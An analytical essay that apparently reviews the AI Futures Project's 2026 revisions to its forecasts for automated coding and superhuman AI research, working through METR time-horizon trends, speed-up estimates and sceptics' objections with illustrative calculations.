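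Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forecaster can turn this trend into a date by choosing the horizon that an Automated Coder would need and counting the doublings left. The group's model does this by estimating how much effective computing power a system would need to reach that horizon and when a company will have it.

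### The April revision

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons:

1. They switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, which showed a faster trend than the previous version.
2. They added results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
3. They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), partly because the new models had continued the fast growth seen since 2024.
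4. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simplified calculation shows how much the last two reasons matter. It assumes, for illustration, that the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours and that a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon takes about 12 doublings, or 66 months at 5.5 months each. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at 4 months each. Of the 24 months saved, 18 come from the faster doubling and 6 from the lower requirement. The group's own dates are earlier than this calculation implies because its model allows the doublings to speed up.

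Kokotajlo and colleagues also mentioned evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still predicted automated research even sooner than the group did. The group gave these predictions little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

The four reasons overlap, since the first three all concern the same trend. Opus 4.6 also counts twice, as a new point on the trend and as a reason to lower the time horizon required for an Automated Coder. This could be legitimate, because how long a task a model can complete is a separate question from how useful a model with that horizon is. But nobody has seen an Automated Coder, so there is little evidence to settle whether the required horizon is three years, one year or one month.

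### The August revision

By August the group saw this as a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research predicts in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check. A system could therefore pass a one-year threshold on those tasks and still be unable to replace a company's engineers.

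The group added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. It prefers the second, because it is easier to say how large a speed-up would amount to an Automated Coder. The simplest version has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

- AI currently makes programmers 2 times as fast.
- The excess over 1 doubles every 5 months. (A speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all.)
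- An Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20.

The excess has to grow from 1 to 19. The time this takes is

5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table shows what happens when one input changes.

| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current speed-up of 1.2 | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
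| Current speed-up of 4 | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Required speed-up of 10 | 3.17 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Required speed-up of 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

Tripling the required speed-up adds only about one and a half doublings, so its exact value has a limited effect on the forecast. The current speed-up matters more and is harder to estimate. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgment between these figures.

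The full model lets the doublings get faster as AI takes over more of the work. Each forecaster then adjusted its results for anything it left out:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

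Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for every method and had a rough answer in mind.

### What the long tails imply

The three forecasters nearly agree about the earliest plausible date, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. No reasonable choice of inputs to the simple calculation gives a date like 2070. Even with a current speed-up of 1.2, a doubling time of 8 months and a required speed-up of 32, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2031. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, it would arrive as late as October 2070 only if the excess doubled once every ten years, and the excess apparently doubled several times in the past year.

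Lifland's tail must therefore mostly represent the possibility that the trend breaks. One reason it might break is that AI companies can't keep increasing their spending at the present rate. Members of the AI Futures Project told a reader that growth in computing power and staff slows later in their projections, which spreads the later dates over more years. Lifland also allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for a shortage of training data. Halstead suggested that AI's judgment and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill and so hold back automation. These forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the tails exclude delays from a ban or a deliberate pause.

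Halstead's forecast shows how to allow for an unidentified obstacle. He gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, 80% by 2035 and 90% by 2050. These figures imply that if there is none by 2030, there is an even chance of one in the next five years, or about 13% a year. If there is still none by 2035, there is an even chance of one in the next 15 years, or about 4.5% a year. As in Davidson's model, each year of failure makes success in the next year look less likely. In Halstead's case, this is because a long delay would suggest that AI still lacks something necessary that the extrapolation leaves out.

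### The November revision

The next surprise was in the opposite direction. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. From this work, METR estimated a twofold acceleration, about 80% of it due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%.

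The group now thinks that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Ajeya Cotra reached a similar conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), calculating that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

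Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty about the inputs. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Running their full model and keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 gave February 2027.

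The last method is the least convincing. It relies on a small, unusual fraction of the simulations, from a model that had just failed badly, and it treats an uncertain estimate as exact. A forecaster might give a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 70% chance if the factor of 1.7 is right and a 25% chance if it is much too high. If the forecaster thinks the two cases are equally likely, the overall forecast should be about 48%. Mowshowitz's estimate is similar, somewhat under 50%, and he worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

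He also thinks that many of these revisions correct an earlier failure to listen to what AI companies were saying about their own progress. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it, so repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign of such a failure. But the three revisions towards earlier dates in one year are weak evidence of this, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The group also changed direction after 2025, which suggests that it was not simply slow to accept evidence against its earlier view. The AI Futures Project's next post, on November 18, proposed a way to slow AI development and did not revise the dates again.

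### Measuring the speed-up

The November revision depends heavily on one company's figures. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the test results, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Attributing 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration to AI would give a factor of only 1.3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

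Employees' own estimates are even less certain. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff used emoji reactions to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October the reported figure had reached 12. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. It had already criticised a more formal survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and wording, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately (METR, 2026).

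Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests these estimates by asking what people would give up to keep their AI models. If AI made researchers 7 times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. He doubts that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest models. Tadepalli says this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare the newest models with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the speed-up compared with having no AI must be larger.

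The effect of exaggeration on the forecast depends on whether the exaggeration is constant. In Anthropic's surveys, staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. The excess over 1 grew 12-fold, or 3.6 doublings, about one every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest model was above Anthropic's usual trend. If staff always report three times the true excess, the real speed-ups were 1.08 and 2. The excess still grew 12-fold, so only the starting point changes, and the forecast moves about eight months later. If instead the first figure was accurate but the second should have been 1.5, the excess doubled only once in seven months. Starting from 1.5 in August 2026, the simple calculation would then give September 2029 instead of May 2028.

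The amount of code written is a more objective measure, though not necessarily a better one. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies researchers have sped up by a factor of more than 2 (Kwa, 2026). That would support Kokotajlo's input, but the argument depends on a line of code being as useful as it was before AI wrote most of it. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

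Some of the acceleration attributed to AI might also have other causes. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but according to Tadepalli it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. He expects that Anthropic increased the latter faster than usual, because more productive researchers can make use of more experiments. If it grew at twice its normal rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, that would account for 31% of a twofold acceleration but 64% of a 1.4-fold one, so his objection is much stronger if the lower estimate is right.

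### Events against AI 2027

The group also checks its dates by comparing events with its 2025 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The scenario starts in April 2025 and has AI go from automated coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 32 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 to 32 months become 32 to 49, which moves the period to between December 2027 and May 2029. At 75%, the period starts around August 2027.

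By August the group's estimate was 70–90%. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he checked, but its revenue figure was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

An average across very different measures can hide large differences between them, however. In the group's earlier gradings, the speed-up from AI was far behind the scenario. The group explained that it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025 because it wrote the scenario before METR published a study in which AI slowed programmers down. But in November it concluded that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Research may have accelerated sharply in between, but such a large swing also shows how poorly anyone can measure the speed-up, which now matters most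 to the forecast.

### Could the trend miss something?

AI performance on software tasks doesn't measure abilities that those tasks don't require. If AGI needs such an ability and researchers don't know how to produce it, performance could keep improving without AGI getting much closer.

In a 2025 forum post, one sceptic argued that AGI had much less than a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years. The sceptic defined AGI as a system that, among other things, learns from as few examples as a person does. They argued that language models can't become AGI, and that nobody could take a completely new approach from first idea to working AGI so quickly. They also thought tests give a misleading picture of language models, because most include only questions that software can grade. Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that language models had not produced a new scientific insight,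 but AI has since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. These results don't answer the point about grading, because a computer can check a proof.

The sceptic's number is much harder to defend than the argument behind it. The sceptic was a little over 95% confident in the argument. If there is even a 10% chance of AGI in the remaining 5% of cases, the overall probability is at least 0.5%, five times the stated maximum. A commenter replied that hardly anyone took language models seriously in 2018, and that an accurate description of their abilities seven years later would have sounded absurd. The sceptic answered that seven years of rapid progress had still not led to AGI. That is true, but a new approach would start with far more computing power and many more researchers than language models had in 2018.

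A more moderate sceptic could expect AI to keep improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers but much more slowly on open-ended ones, and most organisations to adopt it slowly. The AI Futures Project could reply that slow adoption matters less for its first milestones, because only one AI company has to adopt an Automated Coder, and that company's staff already use AI for most of their programming. Hospitals and courts can delay AI's effects on society without delaying that company's research. Slower progress on open-ended tasks is a more serious problem for the group because, as Lorica points out, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If choosing which experiments to run is one of the open-ended tasks that AI does badly, progress could slow before AI replaces researchers.

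Tadepalli places the main difficulty later, between a Superhuman AI Researcher and an AI that matches experts in every field. The group's model treats this step as more AI research, which automated researchers would do quickly. Sceptics think it may require data from the outside world, such as years of results from medicine or business. Tadepalli points out that METR's report gives no evidence about this, because it covers only AI research. The report therefore gives people who expected the step to be slow no reason to revise that forecast.

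Even so, that person should change their forecast. Suppose they gave a 20% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in the next few years, and a 30% chance that, if it did, AGI would follow soon after. The chance of both is then 6%. If they raise the first probability to 50% because of METR's report and leave the second at 30%, the chance of both rises to 15%.
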